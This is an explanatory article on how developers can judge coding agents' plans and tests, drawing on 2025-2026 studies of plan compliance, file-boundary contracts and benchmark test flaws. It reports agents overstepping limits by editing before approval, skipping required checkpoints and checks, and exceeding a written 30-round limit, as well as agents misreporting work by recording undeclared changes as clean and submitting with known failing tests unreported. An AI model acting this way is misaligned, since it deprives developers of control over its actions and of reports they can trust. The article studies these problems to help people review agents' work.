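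A developer who only reads plans may get less out of them than these participants did, because the participants had to work out the missing rules and write them down. In the projects that Agarwal, Singhal and colleagues studied, agents drafted most of the specifications. Most people who used specification tools, rather than built them, read only parts of the drafts or had other agents review them. Most interviewees said that specifications made agents more reliable, but they could not separate this effect from improvements in the models. One team that compared the two approaches reported that specification-driven runs used two to three times as many tokens (the units of text that AI companies charge for) and took about twice as long. After months of use, the team could not show that the code had improved.

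More detail does not always help, either. *When Prompt Under-Specification Improves Code Correctness* (2026) reports that, on one set of programming problems, removing or altering parts of the description led to correct code more often. The result also depends on how a request is worded and structured, not only on how complete it is.

### Judging whether a plan fits

A developer reading a plan can easily miss that it lacks the rules that made the difference in Onagh and Nayebi's experiment. The shop's four steps all look sensible, and none of them mentions shoe sizes. Published plans seldom cover such rules. In *An Exploratory Study of Agent Plans for Agentic AI Coding Tools* (2026), the plan files that developers had saved in open-source projects mostly covered implementation steps, the files involved and testing. The researchers saw no use of these files to clarify requirements.

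Misread requirements are nevertheless a leading cause of failure. *A Unified Issue Resolution Benchmark for Requirement Clarification, Planning, and Code Generation* (2026) compares agents' recorded actions with validated requirements and plans, and assigns each unsolved task to the stage that mainly went wrong. Missed requirements were the largest category for most combinations of agent and model, accounting for 24.5% to 46.0% of tasks. Planning errors accounted for 5.5% to 17.8%, and coding errors for 7.4% to 37.4%.

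Two agents can also fail at different points while succeeding about equally often. Using the same model, DeepSeek-V4-Pro, Codex solved 40.5% of the tasks and Claude Code solved 39.3%. Codex missed requirements on 26.4% of tasks and went wrong in writing or checking code on 23.9%, compared with 40.5% and 7.4% for Claude Code. A careful reader could therefore have caught more errors in Claude Code's plans than in Codex's, but fewer in its code.

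A plan built on a misunderstanding can be coherent. *Failure as a Process* (2026), a study of agents that work through the command line, traces 30.7% of the agents' decisive errors to a false premise about the task or the computer they were running on. After adopting the premise, the agents reasoned consistently with it. In *LoLBench* (2026), which gives agents long feature proposals for large systems, nearly all planning failures came from flawed plans rather than abandoned ones.

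People are not especially good at spotting such flaws. *Plan-Then-Execute* (2025) describes an experiment in which people worked with an AI agent on everyday tasks. The agent's plans could be "convincingly wrong", and letting users take part in planning did not make their trust match the plans' quality. Users improved some flawed plans but made some good ones worse. A preliminary study, *Evaluating Human Trust in LLM-Based Planners* (2025), found signs that letting a model refine its plan raised people's trust without making them better at judging the plan. Neither experiment involved programming, and experienced developers may do better with software they know well. Still, developers who ask an agent to revise a plan may become more confident in it without judging it any better.

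*Bootstrapping Coding Agents* (2026) recommends testing a specification by giving it to two engineers, or two separate AI models, and checking whether their programs behave alike. This test doesn't rely on the reader's judgement. If only one program stored the shoe size, the shop would learn that its plan left the matter open. But the test wouldn't reveal the omission if both programs left the size out.

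### Measuring whether agents follow a plan

*From Plan to Action* (Liu, Dehghan and colleagues, 2026) is the largest study of whether agents follow their plans. It covers 21,120 trajectories, the step-by-step records of what an agent did. All come from SWE-agent, a program that lets a language model search, edit and run code. The researchers ran it with four models (GPT-5 mini, DeepSeek-V3, DeepSeek-R1 and Devstral-small, all from 2025 or earlier) on issues from two versions of SWE-bench.

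SWE-agent's standard plan has four phases. The agent finds and reads the relevant files (navigation), writes a test that fails because of the bug (reproduction), changes the code (patching), and tests the patch (validation). The researchers compared this plan with seven alternatives: no plan, a plan without reproduction, one without validation, one that added runs of the project's existing tests, one that added a closing summary, one that put patching before reproduction, and the standard plan repeated to the agent every five steps.

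To score a trajectory, they label each action with its phase and calculate three numbers:

- Phase compliance is the share of planned phases that appear at least once.
- Order compliance is the largest number of planned phases whose first appearances come in the planned order, divided by the number of planned phases.
- Phase fidelity is the number of planned phases divided by the number of planned phases plus any other kinds of phase that appear. It falls below 1 when the agent does something outside the plan.

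Overall plan compliance is the geometric mean of these three scores, the cube root of their product. A low score on any one lowers the result, and a zero makes it zero.

In one of the paper's examples, the agent reads some files, patches the code and submits the patch. It covers two of the four phases, so its phase compliance is 0.5. Those phases are in the right order but are only half the plan, so its order compliance is also 0.5. It does nothing outside the plan, so its fidelity is 1. In another example, the agent covers all four phases but starts reproduction at step 1, before navigation at step 5, followed by patching at step 8 and validation at step 10. Three of the four first appearances are in order, so its order compliance is 0.75. In the table, this agent is assumed to have done nothing outside the plan.

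| Trajectory | Phase compliance | Order compliance | Phase fidelity | Overall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Skips reproduction and validation | 0.5 | 0.5 | 1 | ∛0.25 ≈ 0.63 |
| Covers every phase, with reproduction before navigation | 1 | 0.75 | 1 | ∛0.75 ≈ 0.91 |

Neither agent fixed its bug. The one that scored 0.91 kept rewriting its reproduction test before it had looked properly at the code. These scores measure which phases occurred and in what order, but not how well the agent carried them out, so a useless test counts as much as a good one. They can also penalise sensible behaviour. GPT-5 mini and Devstral-small often ran the project's existing tests, which Liu and colleagues consider useful, but this lowered their fidelity because the standard plan doesn't include it.

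### What happened when the plan changed

Models differed a good deal in how closely they followed the standard plan. Devstral-small nearly always followed the four phases in order but added others. DeepSeek-V3 kept to the planned phases but often skipped some, GPT-5 mini usually skipped reproduction, and DeepSeek-R1 followed the plan least.

Three of the models complied with the plan more on the issues they solved, though the difference was statistically significant only for Devstral-small and DeepSeek-R1. GPT-5 mini tended to comply more on the issues it failed to solve, but not significantly so. It often skipped reproduction on easy issues and followed the plan more closely on hard ones. If a developer sees GPT-5 mini working through every phase, it might therefore be having trouble with the issue.

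Changing the plan while keeping the issues and models the same gives better evidence of what plans do. When Liu and colleagues removed the plan, every model solved fewer issues. The loss was small for Devstral-small and GPT-5 mini, which still followed much of the standard workflow, and larger for the DeepSeek models. But each model also solved some issues that it had failed to solve with the plan. Across the four models, 31 such cases remained after the researchers allowed for chance variation between runs. With the plan, the models had written a faulty reproduction test and kept trying to satisfy it. Without the plan, they skipped the test and wrote a correct patch, possibly because they had seen the fix in training.

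An incomplete plan did more harm overall than no plan. GPT-5 mini, for example, did much worse when the plan left out validation, which had let it find and correct its own bad patches. DeepSeek-R1 is a less convincing example. It began sending badly formatted commands on 349 of 497 issues when the researchers removed reproduction from the plan, and on 413 when they only added a request for a summary at the end. This probably has more to do with the model being very sensitive to its instructions than with planning. The poor plans in the experiment were also all generic plans with a phase missing, and none contained a wrong design, as the shop's plan without sizes did.

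Repeating the plan every five steps helped all four models solve more issues. Compliance rose for DeepSeek-V3 and stayed about the same for the others, so the reminders may have worked partly by bringing the agents back from irrelevant parts of the project. On SWE-bench Pro, the harder of the two benchmarks, compliance was 13% lower on average, but this covers only 31 issues, which the researchers chose because at least one model could solve them. On these issues, the DeepSeek models in particular often alternated between searching and patching and never reached validation.

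These results concern a general routine for fixing bugs, but a developer who approves a plan usually approves a design for one feature, with its own files, rules and steps. An agent could build the shop's notifications without ever removing an address and still score 1, as long as it navigated, reproduced, patched and validated in that order.

### Following a particular design

In *ANCHOR*, Zhu, Lei and colleagues (2026) tested agents on instructions closer to the plans developers approve. They gave agents 358 tasks from real projects, with an average of about eight specific instructions each, such as to edit only one folder, reproduce the bug before fixing it, or add a certain test. They checked both the diff and the record of the agent's actions. The best of 19 combinations of agent software and model, Cline with Claude Opus 4.8, followed 70.1% of the individual instructions but met every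 requirement on only 19.0% of the tasks.

If the agent had broken instructions independently at that rate, it would have followed all eight on only about 6% of tasks, so its violations probably cluster in particular tasks. The all-or-nothing score is severe because an agent that leaves one line out of its report fails, just like one that breaks a public interface. But another AI model judged many of the items, and when it disagreed with human engineers, it was often more lenient.

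Averaged over 14 of the combinations, agents followed 66.6% of the instructions limiting the scope of the change, 50.1% of those about workflow and 41.0% of those about reporting. The added instructions hardly affected how many tasks the agents completed. An agent can therefore fix the bug and pass the tests while ignoring conditions the developer set.

Agents also skip the pauses at which a developer is supposed to approve the plan. At least 15 of the 32 reviews of agent runs in *AgentLens* (2026) mentioned skipped or merged steps, edits made before approval, or a failure to stop at a required checkpoint. Agents can skip the checks in a plan too. In *VISTA* (2026), agents building web applications from visual designs were told to compare each finished page with its design, but 73.0% of the runs contained no such comparison, and 44.5% had no record of the agent opening a picture of the design.

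Following a document closely also causes trouble when the document is wrong. In *Stale Instruction Files Override the Code in Coding Agents* (2026), the agent Codex CLI worked on projects whose instruction file no longer matched the code. In 20 of 80 runs it rewrote working code to fit the file, and in 17 of those 20 the project's original tests then failed. The agent stopped doing this after the researchers added one sentence to the instructions.

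A mismatch between a specification and the code can have two causes. In an example from Agarwal, Singhal and colleagues, the specification sets a login session to expire after 30 minutes, but in the code it lasts 60. The agent may have departed from the specification, or someone may have deliberately changed the limit later and forgotten to update the document. Comparing the specification with the code reveals the mismatch, but a person has to decide which one to correct.

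### From a correct step to correct code

An agent can follow a sound plan and still write the wrong code. *Understanding and Bridging the Planner-Coder Gap* (2025) examined systems in which one AI agent writes the plan and another writes the code. Faulty logic in the plan caused 15.3% of the failures it analysed, and ambiguity in the original request caused 9.3%. In the remaining three-quarters, the plan was logically correct but the coding agent still got the code wrong. One plan included an instruction to remove all duplicates but no definition of a duplicate. The shop's fourth step has the same weakness, because "remove each address" could mean from one list or from all of them.

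This seems to conflict with the benchmark in which missed requirements were usually the largest problem. The difference is probably in the requests. That benchmark tests whether agents can work out requirements nobody has stated, whereas few of the failures in the planner-coder study involved an unclear request. When the request is clear, more of the remaining errors will be in the code. Developers therefore still have reason to read the code for the difficult steps, even with a clear request and a sensible plan.

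Agents are unreliable at checking finished code against a specification. In *SpecGuardBench* (2026), four coding agents wrote tests to decide whether code met a written specification. They detected violations on most tasks, but they also raised false alarms by testing for requirements that were not in the specification. No agent produced a faithful set of checks on more than 63% of the tasks.

Repeated checking can find many errors before a program is run. In a codebase of about 717,000 lines, a developer and an agent first refined a specification until they considered it final. *Specification-first convergence with an AI coding agent* (2026) reports that the agent at first declined to implement it, because a partial change across 160 files would have left the program inconsistent, but then did the work in three stages. According to Abdo and Brom's *A Gated Spec-Driven Workflow* (2026), the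 project fixed 201 defects before anyone ran the program, over 31 rounds of checking, first of the specification and then of the code. These results come from a single project. Nobody reviewed the code by hand, so the number of remaining defects is unknown.

### Checking a change against the files it was meant to touch

A developer can check one part of a plan, the files the agent was supposed to change, without interpreting any code. *Toward Bounding Coding-Agent Autonomy in Software Maintenance* (Eun, Lee and colleagues, 2026) calls its version of this a boundary contract, a machine-readable list that gives files one of four roles for a particular task. The agent may change editable files, should read inspect-only files without changing them, and must leave protected files alone. Required files are necessary for the task and often include tests that the request never mentions.

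For the shop's notifications, the list would allow edits to the product page and the code that updates stock, require edits to a test file, and forbid edits to the payment code. After the run, the developer compares the list with the diff and can immediately see whether the agent changed a payment file or left the test file untouched, however convincing its explanation is.

Eun and colleagues tried such contracts on 40 maintenance tasks in one company's software, which has more than 2,900 Java and XML files. A separate agent drafted each contract from general knowledge of the codebase, without seeing the expected answer. The same Codex-based coding agent then did every task once with the contract and once without it:

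| Result over 40 tasks | Without contract | With contract |
|---|---|---|
| Unnecessary edits | 56 | 22 |
| Expected edits left out | 62 | 34 |
| Tasks with the required tests | 11 | 26 |
| Strictly acceptable patches | 9 | 18 |

A strictly acceptable patch had all the required behaviour and tests, and reviewers found no serious defect or risk of regression in it. The contract may have helped just by pointing the agent to the right files. Eun and colleagues examined this using the 21 tasks in which both runs changed at least one file in common. Unnecessary edits still fell from 29 to 9, and acceptable patches rose from 7 to 11. Finding the right files is therefore less likely to explain the whole improvement, though the runs could have differed in which other files they found.

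The pilot was small and used one agent, with a single run per condition. An AI model drafted the assessments, a person corrected them, and nobody ran the project's full test suite on the patches. More than half of the patches made with a contract were still unacceptable, in some cases because the contract was too narrow. A file list also can't reveal mistakes made within the permitted files, such as failing to remove addresses or removing too many.

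The contracts in the pilot were only advice to the agent, and it matters who checks the changes against them. In Abdo and Brom's workflow, a person approves every document before work goes on, each task lists the files it may change, and a coordinating agent compares those lists with the actual changes after every block of tasks. Over nine features, the agents that did the tasks left only one undeclared change in the project folder. The coordinating agent followed its instructions less reliably. It was told to stop work whenever it found an undeclared change, but it stopped in only four of the 11 checks (out of 247) where it recorded one, and it recorded some other undeclared changes as clean. Many of the changes it recorded in those 11 checks came from requests that Abdo and Brom had made along the way. They also cite a study by Dhruv and colleagues in which an agent with a written limit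 of 30 rounds went on to 67, while limits enforced in code held. A short script can compare two lists of files, so a team has little reason to leave that check to the agent.

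## What passing an independent test suite shows

Developers mostly find out whether an agent's code works by running tests. Tests are most useful for this when the agent did not write them, as with a project's existing tests, tests a colleague wrote for the new change, or a benchmark's hidden tests. An agent that writes its own tests can repeat the same misunderstanding in the code and the tests, as the shop's agent did with email addresses.

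### What a pass proves

When a test suite passes, every tested input produced the result that the test's author expected, at least on the computer that ran it. Correct code must produce what the requester needs for every input that can occur. Code can therefore pass and still be wrong, either because it fails on an input nobody tested or because the test's author expected the wrong result.

Suppose the shop sells three pairs of socks for the price of two, with the cheapest pair free, but a bug charges customers for all three. OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) describes the two sets of tests SWE-bench would use to score a fix. Fail-to-pass tests fail on the old code and should pass once the bug is fixed. Pass-to-pass tests pass on the old code and should still pass after the fix, so they catch regressions. The shop's developer writes one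 fail-to-pass test, which checks that socks at €4, €5 and €6 cost €11 together. An older pass-to-pass test checks that a single €5 pair costs €5.

The agent's fix subtracts the price of the first pair in the basket, because the agent assumes that the basket lists the cheapest pair first:

| Basket, in the order the customer filled it | Right price | Price after the agent's fix | Test |
|---|---|---|---|
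| €5 | €5 | €5 | Pass-to-pass |
| €4, €5, €6 | €11 | €11 | Fail-to-pass |
| €6, €5, €4 | €11 | €9 | None |

Both tests pass, but a customer who adds the same socks in reverse order pays €2 too little. With 40 kinds of socks on sale, there are 64,000 ways to add three pairs to a basket one after another, too many for anyone to test, and the new test covers one of them. A developer who sees the test pass assumes that the code handles other baskets correctly too. That would be true if the fix followed the general rule, but this one doesn't, and the test passes either way.

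Wrong expectations are harder to notice, because the test looks like the standard. OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations*, an audit published in July 2026, found that some task descriptions in SWE-bench Pro contradict the hidden tests, so an agent that follows the description will fail. OpenAI also found that some tests in the original SWE-bench could fail because of the operating system or Python version rather than a fault in the code. And tests of prices don't show whether the page loads quickly, whether strangers can read customers' addresses, or whether the next developer can follow the code.

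The computer scientist Edsger Dijkstra observed around 1970 that testing can show that a program has bugs but never that it has none. This limit became a practical problem in automated program repair, where software tries many edits to faulty code until the tests pass. *SWE-ABS* (Yu, Cao and colleagues, 2026) cites two 2015 papers, by Qi and colleagues and by Smith and colleagues, for the distinction between a plausible patch, which passes all the tests, and a correct one, which fixes the bug. Researchers say that a plausible but incorrect patch overfits the tests. The sock fix overfits because it gives the right result for the tested basket but doesn't follow the rule.

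A benchmark's fail-to-pass tests come from a fix that a person has already written, but a developer who asks an agent for something new may have only the project's older tests. Tests written for the fix can catch many faulty patches that other checks miss. Help Net Security's *AI vulnerability patching has a grading problem* (2026) describes a study in which researchers at Northwestern University gave agents 112 real security bugs from 84 open-source projects. The newest Claude model they tested stopped the crash about 90% of the time, but only about 61% of its patches passed the tests that the maintainers had added with the real fix. In an example from the programming language PHP, one patch corrects the faulty logic and another raises an error for any unusual input, including input PHP should accept. Both pass all of PHP's existing tests, but only the first passes the test written for the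 fix.

### Whether maintainers would accept passing patches

In March 2026 METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, published a study of whether project maintainers would accept patches that had passed their project's tests. METR took the patches from earlier runs by the research group Epoch AI. They covered 95 tasks from SWE-bench Verified, a set of 500 that engineers had screened for unclear requests and unfair tests. Five models had written the patches: Claude 3.5 Sonnet, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, Claude Opus 4, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and GPT-5.

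Four active maintainers reviewed 296 of these patches on GitHub. Two worked on scikit-learn, a machine-learning library, one on the documentation tool Sphinx and one on the testing tool pytest. By METR's counts, 265 of the patches had passed the hidden tests. The other 31 had failed, and METR included them to check whether the tests were rejecting good work. The maintainers did not know whether a person or an AI model had written a patch. They had no working test system for these old versions of the code, so METR told them that the patches had passed automated tests. It also asked them to overlook missing tests, since nobody had asked the agents to write any. The maintainers either accepted each patch or requested changes and gave the main reason.

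Reviewers are not perfectly consistent, so METR also gave the maintainers 47 human-written patches that the projects had merged long before. The maintainers accepted only 68% of these, and METR divided each model's acceptance rate by that figure. For example, if maintainers would accept a model's patches on 34% of tasks, its adjusted score is 34 ÷ 68, or 50%.

Before this adjustment, the models scored an average of 34.9 percentage points lower with the maintainers than with the tests. After it, the gap was 24.2 points. These figures imply that the models passed the tests on about 58% of the tasks and would have had patches merged on about 23%, or 33% after the adjustment. That means maintainers accepted about 39% of the agents' passing patches, compared with 68% of the human ones.

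The adjustment is rough because it depends on only 47 patches, so the true acceptance rate for human patches could plausibly be anywhere from about 55% to 80%. The gap would be about 16 points at the lower rate and 29 at the higher, so sampling error in the baseline is unlikely to explain it. Maintainers may also have recognised some of the human patches, which were already part of their projects. That would have raised the baseline and made the gap look larger than it is.

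Maintainers may reject a patch that works correctly for poor code quality, such as verbose code or disregard for the project's conventions. METR separated these rejections from those for core functionality, where the patch doesn't solve the problem or has bugs, and those for breaking other code. It shows the breakdown in a chart without stating the percentages, but its published examples include rejections for core functionality and for breaking other code. The 24-point gap therefore overstates how often the tests passed faulty code, though they did pass some.

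The mix of reasons varied by model. Claude 3.7 Sonnet passed the tests more often than Claude 3.5 Sonnet, but maintainers also found more core failures among its passing patches. With Claude Opus 4, many tasks moved from failing the tests to passing them with only quality problems, and Claude Sonnet 4.5 mostly improved on quality. GPT-5 was considerably weaker on quality than the Anthropic models. If this pattern has continued, functional errors may make up less of the gap for today's models, though five models are limited evidence.

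The study covers agents from mid-2024 to late 2025 and gave them one attempt at each task, whereas a human contributor would normally get comments and try again. METR does not interpret the gap as a limit on what agents can do, and thinks better prompting could solve many of the quality problems. It estimated that scores from maintainers were rising 9.6 points a year more slowly than scores from tests. That estimate is weak, because the difference fell to 4.1 points, with a standard error of 12.1, when METR kept only the best models of their time.

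FrontierCode is a newer benchmark that also measures whether maintainers would merge a change. According to Cognition's *Introducing FrontierCode*, more than 20 open-source maintainers wrote its tasks and spent over 40 hours on each. The grading combines tests with written criteria for style, scope and the quality of the agent's own tests. Hyrax's *FrontierCode* (2026) reports that Claude Opus 4.8 had the top score on the hardest subset in June 2026, at 13.4%. This doesn't replicate METR's result, because the tasks are different and the score comes from the hardest of them. Stronger models have appeared since. Cognition sells a coding agent, and Hyrax is a software vendor.

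### Writing harder tests for patches that passed

Maintainers judge patches on both function and taste, but stricter tests can check function alone. Yu, Cao and colleagues collected 11,041 patches by 30 leading agents on SWE-bench Verified, all of which had passed the original tests. They had GPT-5 write additional tests. It first wrote tests for the code that each fix affects, including lines the tests had not yet run. It then wrote deliberately faulty versions of the correct fix and added tests to catch those that the tests still accepted. The stronger tests rejected 2,184 of the patches, or 19.8%.

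One group of rejected patches was for Django, a framework for building websites. The task was to change how Django passes a database password to another program, which accepts only text. The reference fix converts the password to text first. Twenty-five of the agents' patches don't, so they fail if the password is a number. The original test didn't catch this because it used only the password "secret". The request didn't cover numeric passwords, so the new test is arguably too strict.

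The researchers checked for this problem by hand. In 53 of the 500 tasks, the new tests required details specific to the reference fix, so the researchers rewrote them. Without those tasks, 1,683 rejections remain, or 15.2% of the passing patches. Roughly 15% to 20% of the passing patches were probably wrong. Of 100 rejected patches the researchers examined in detail, 47 contained faulty logic, and 35 handled the main case but missed others, as the sock fix did.

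Making the tests run more of the code helped little. Newly written tests exposed at least one wrong patch in 190 tasks, and tests for lines that had not yet run raised this to 198. The tests aimed at particular faulty versions then raised it to 251. A line can run during a test and still compute the wrong answer for another input, so high coverage is weak evidence that a suite would detect a mistake. The number of errors found also depends on how thoroughly someone tests. UTBoost, an earlier project that added tests to the same benchmark, rejected only 105 of the 11,041 patches.

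Tests for a bug also tend to leave out the conditions that reviewers care about. *SWE-Gate* (He, Wang and colleagues, 2026) builds 303 repair tasks in 75 Python projects around requirements taken from real review comments. In one comment on Pydantic, a data-checking library, a reviewer pointed out that a working change would break programs written for the old interface. Every task has a functional test for the bug and a separate test for the requirement. In one task, a program must raise an error when someone tries to save an unsupported type of data, and the requirement is that the error message names the type.

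Four models produced 644 patches that passed the functional tests, but 221 of those patches (34%) broke the requirement, even though the agent had received it in writing. GPT-5.5, the strongest of the four, broke it in 67 of its 227 passing patches (30%), and in 45% when the researchers withheld the requirement. Putting the requirement in writing helped, but a test for it was still needed.

These patches fail the written request, so they are wrong in a stricter sense than patches that merely fail to please a maintainer. But the percentages don't carry over to ordinary work, because the researchers created the bugs artificially and kept only tasks where a plausible fix could fail the requirement. For many everyday bugs, any plausible fix would meet it.

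### Security, speed and maintainability

Tests can check security by attempting an attack, but they cover only the attacks their writers thought of. In *SecProbe* (Luo, Huang and colleagues, 2026), AI agents built 353 small software projects with planted security flaws and tests that tried to exploit them. Coding agents then had to find and repair the flaws without breaking the program. The best combination of model and agent software passed all the tests on 28.3% of the tasks.

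The researchers also reviewed one patch per task. An AI model rated each patch twice, in separate runs, against a reference repair. If the two ratings differed by more than 20 points out of 100, a security expert decided. The experts judged 8 of 100 passing patches to be incomplete. The paper counts 253 failures among the 353 patches reviewed, so these 100 appear to be all the passing ones. The researchers do not explain how they chose each task's patch.

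The true share of incomplete repairs is probably higher than 8%. The experts saw only 41 patches and judged 29 of them incomplete, including the 8 that had passed. Even if the other 12 had all passed too, the experts saw at most 20 of the 100 passing patches. When both ratings were wrong in the same way, nobody with security training looked at the patch.

A security test can also pass for an unrelated reason. In one of the tasks that Luo and colleagues describe, the program must refuse any one-time code that someone has already used. The agent's test sent the same request twice, and the program refused the second request, but only because another part of it was out of date. When the researchers updated that part and reused the code, the program accepted it. A person could easily write the same misleading test.

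Tests that accompany a performance fix often give no evidence about speed. *Merged, Not Measured* (2026) examines agents' fixes for performance problems in open-source projects. In most of the merged fixes that came with tests, the tests also pass on the unfixed code, so they can't show that the fix made anything faster. These tests aren't independent, since they came with the fixes, but an independent suite made up only of pass-to-pass tests would have the same problem.

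Maintainability problems may not appear until someone has to change the code again. In SlopCodeBench, an experiment by Orlanski and colleagues, agents repeatedly extended their own code as the requirements changed, working through 20 problems split into 93 stages. Repeated or redundant code increased in 89.8% of the runs, according to TechRadar's *What AI coding benchmarks still miss about software quality*, an opinion piece by a software executive. In 80% of the runs, more of the program's complexity ended up inside functions that were already too complex. These figures include code that failed its tests, so they don't measure how often passing code is hard to maintain, but this kind of damage can build up while every test still passes.

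### Correct fixes that fail

Good work can also fail tests, usually because the tests require a detail that the request didn't specify. In February 2026, OpenAI published an audit of 138 tasks from SWE-bench Verified that its model o3 had not solved consistently. At least six engineers reviewed each task, and they found serious flaws in the tests or description for 59.4% of the tasks. In 35.5% of the tasks, the tests required particular implementation details, and in 18.8% they checked for features the description didn't mention.

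One task asks the agent to make a diagram tool show the types that programmers have written in their code. The hidden tests load a function called `get_annotation`, a name that appears nowhere in the request. If an agent solves the problem completely but gives its function another name, the tests will crash before they check anything.

The 59.4% rate applies only to the tasks OpenAI audited, which were ones its model often failed. That is 82 flawed tasks, or 16% of the benchmark's 500, and there may be more among the tasks nobody audited. *Autonomous Code Review* (2026) reports that these flaws remained after an earlier screening had removed 68.3% of the sample.

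Aggarwal and Hu (2026), in *Spec-Test Coverage Gap*, asked two AI models whether all reasonable correct fixes for each task would pass its tests, and flagged a task only if both models predicted that some would fail. They flagged 23% of the tasks in SWE-bench Verified and 35% of the public ones in SWE-bench Pro. On Verified, the top 30 agents solved an average of 31% of the flagged tasks and 88% of the others.

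Difficult tasks might also have stricter tests, so the comparison doesn't show whether the failed patches were correct. Aggarwal and Hu therefore had a model loosen the flagged tests and reran 2,186 patches that had failed them, and 61% passed. Some of those patches are probably wrong, because a looser test also lets in bad patches. When the researchers made the model loosen tests that neither judge had flagged, 29% of the patches that had failed those tests now passed. Most of these came from five tasks, and in four of the five, the patches the researchers inspected fixed the reported case but missed a related one.

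METR found much less of this. Its maintainers reviewed failed patches for 27 issues and accepted a patch for only one of them. The disagreement may be smaller than it looks, because the same maintainers also turned down about 61% of the patches that had passed, often for poor quality. They would presumably have turned down many working patches among the failures too. METR's models were also older on the whole, so more of their failures may have been real.

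SWE-bench Verified's tests accept some wrong patches and reject some correct ones. The stronger tests of Yu, Cao and colleagues lower the top agents' scores by an average of 14.6 percentage points, while Aggarwal and Hu's loosened tests would raise them by 7 to 12 points if every patch that passed counted as correct. These errors partly cancel out in an average score, but that doesn't help a developer who has to decide about one patch. SWE-bench Pro has both kinds of error too. In its July 2026 audit, OpenAI estimated that about 30% of the benchmark's tasks are broken, some because their tests are too strict and others because their tests let incomplete fixes through.

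An agent can also pass an overly strict test from memory. In one Django task, the tests require a new setting, `edit_only`, that the request does not clearly specify. OpenAI found that its model GPT-5.2 recalled the setting from Django's published release notes while working on the task. Passing that test shows knowledge of Django's history, which would be no use in a company's private code.

### The case for relying on tests

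METR's figures also give a good reason to run tests. Its maintainers accepted about 39% of the patches that passed and, judging by that one issue in 27, about 4% of those that failed. Before the tests ran, the odds that a maintainer would accept a patch were about 0.32 to 1. A pass doubled the odds to about 0.65 to 1, and a failure cut them to about 0.04 to 1, an eighth of what they had been. The figure for failures comes from very few patches, but even if it were three times as high, a failure would still shift the odds more than a pass. A developer who sends failing work back to the agent will rarely reject good work, at least when the tests are as carefully screened as these.

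Tests are also more consistent than people. METR's maintainers rejected about a third of the human patches that their own projects had already merged. Running the same test on the same code nearly always gives the same result, so a developer can run a suite before and after a change and attribute a new failure to the change.

Once a test suite exists, a project can run thousands of tests after every edit, including tests for old bugs that nobody on the team remembers, without taking up anyone's time. The agent can also use test failures to correct its work, as GPT-5 mini did with its own bad patches in Liu and colleagues' experiment.

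Better tests don't have to be expensive either. Yu, Cao and colleagues spent about five dollars for each task whose tests they strengthened. Their method starts from a known correct fix, which a team building something new doesn't have. But the team can write tests from the request before the agent starts, and include inputs that a careless solution would get wrong. For the sock offer, one more test with the same three pairs in reverse order would have caught the mistake.

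## What passing tests show when the agent wrote them

Coding agents often write tests along with their code, and the results appear in the same list as those of the project's older tests. A pass is weaker evidence that the code is correct when the agent wrote the test, because the agent can misread the task and put the same mistake in both the code and the expected result, as happened with the email addresses at the shop's checkout.

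### One misreading in both the code and the test

Suppose a shop asks an agent to let customers return shoes for 30 days after delivery. The shop's published terms include an example: customers who receive shoes on 1 March can return them until the end of 31 March. The agent doesn't look at the terms and counts the day of delivery as day 1, which makes 30 March the last day. Its code accepts a return when fewer than 30 days have passed since delivery (`(today - delivered).days < 30`). The agent then writes a test for the last day it would allow and the day after. A colleague who hasn't seen the code writes another test from the terms.

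| Return of shoes delivered on 1 March | Agent's code | Agent's test expects | Colleague's test expects |
|---|---|---|---|
| 30 March (29 days later) | Accepts | Acceptance | Not tested |
| 31 March (30 days later) | Refuses | Refusal | Acceptance |
| 1 April (31 days later) | Refuses | Not tested | Refusal |

The agent's test passes, and it looks careful because it checks the exact day the answer changes. The colleague's test fails on 31 March and exposes the error. Once someone corrects the code, the agent's test will fail, and another agent that sees the failure might put the error back.

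The colleague's test is independent because its dates come from the terms, which the agent's misreading could not affect. If the colleague had run the agent's code and copied the answers into a test, that test would contain the same error even though a person wrote it.

An agent can also understand the request and write correct code but test only part of it. *Who Verifies the Builder?* (Sion and April, 2026) treats this as a separate problem from a misreading shared by the code and its tests. The software works for now, but a later change could break the untested part while every test still passes.

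In practice, the two problems are hard to tell apart. *TDD-Agent* (2026) describes an agent that writes tests and code and revises both after each run. In most of its failures, the finished code passed the agent's own tests but failed the project's held-out tests. Either a misreading or a gap in the agent's tests could cause this.

### How much an agent's own pass is worth

In *Built on Broken Assumptions (BOBA)*, Cuadron and Gupta (2026) gave ten models series of 20 consecutive requests, drawn from the histories of 140 Python projects. The agents started each request from the code they had left after the previous one. Hidden tests checked every submission, but the agents never learned the results. In 59% of the submissions that failed the hidden tests for their own request, the agent had run tests before submitting and they had all passed.

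The two Amazon researchers also compared 300 failed submissions with 300 accepted ones, using earlier runs of five models. The agent's last test run was clean for 78% of the failed submissions and 73% of the accepted ones. The likelihood ratio of a clean run is 0.73 ÷ 0.78, or 0.94. Because this is so close to 1, a clean run gave a developer practically no information about whether a submission would be accepted. Many of these runs covered the project's whole test suite, so the problem isn't limited to tests the agent had just written.

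The tests may still have helped the agents. An agent usually fixes the failures it sees before submitting, so the errors that remain are mostly ones its tests can't detect. A developer who sees only the final test result therefore learns little from it, but the earlier output can be more useful. In at least 43 of the 300 failed submissions, a test that failed in the hidden check had already failed in the agent's own run, and the agent submitted without having reported it fixed.

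Sion and April compared an agent's own tests with tests from a second agent that started in a fresh conversation. Both agents used Claude Sonnet 5.5. The first agent wrote three small web services five times each. The second wrote tests from the specification alone, then added more after reading the code. The researchers ran both sets of tests on versions of the services that contained 46 deliberate faults.

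The builder's tests caught an average of 85.1% of the faults, and the verifier's caught 95.4%. The verifier's tests did better on 11 faults, worse on one, and the same on the other 34. In one service, for example, the builder's code recognised a repeated payment request even after the customer had logged in again, which prevented a double charge. But the builder's tests never included a second login, so they missed a fault that broke this protection.

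Sion and April found gaps in the builder's tests but no shared misreadings, because the builder's code was correct in all 15 runs. They had given a strong model precise specifications, and a vaguer request might well have produced such misreadings. The experiment supports using a fresh conversation to find untested behaviour, but it can't show whether a second agent would avoid the first one's misunderstanding.

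Using a different company's model to verify the work may not help. *N-Version Programming with Coding Agents* (2026) compared programs that agents had written separately from one specification, and found groups of programs that failed on the same inputs, even across different agents and programming languages. In Sion and April's experiment, a verifier using GPT-5.5 did no better than the builder's own tests, although that may be due to the particular model rather than to its coming from a different company.

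### Tests that pass for the wrong reason

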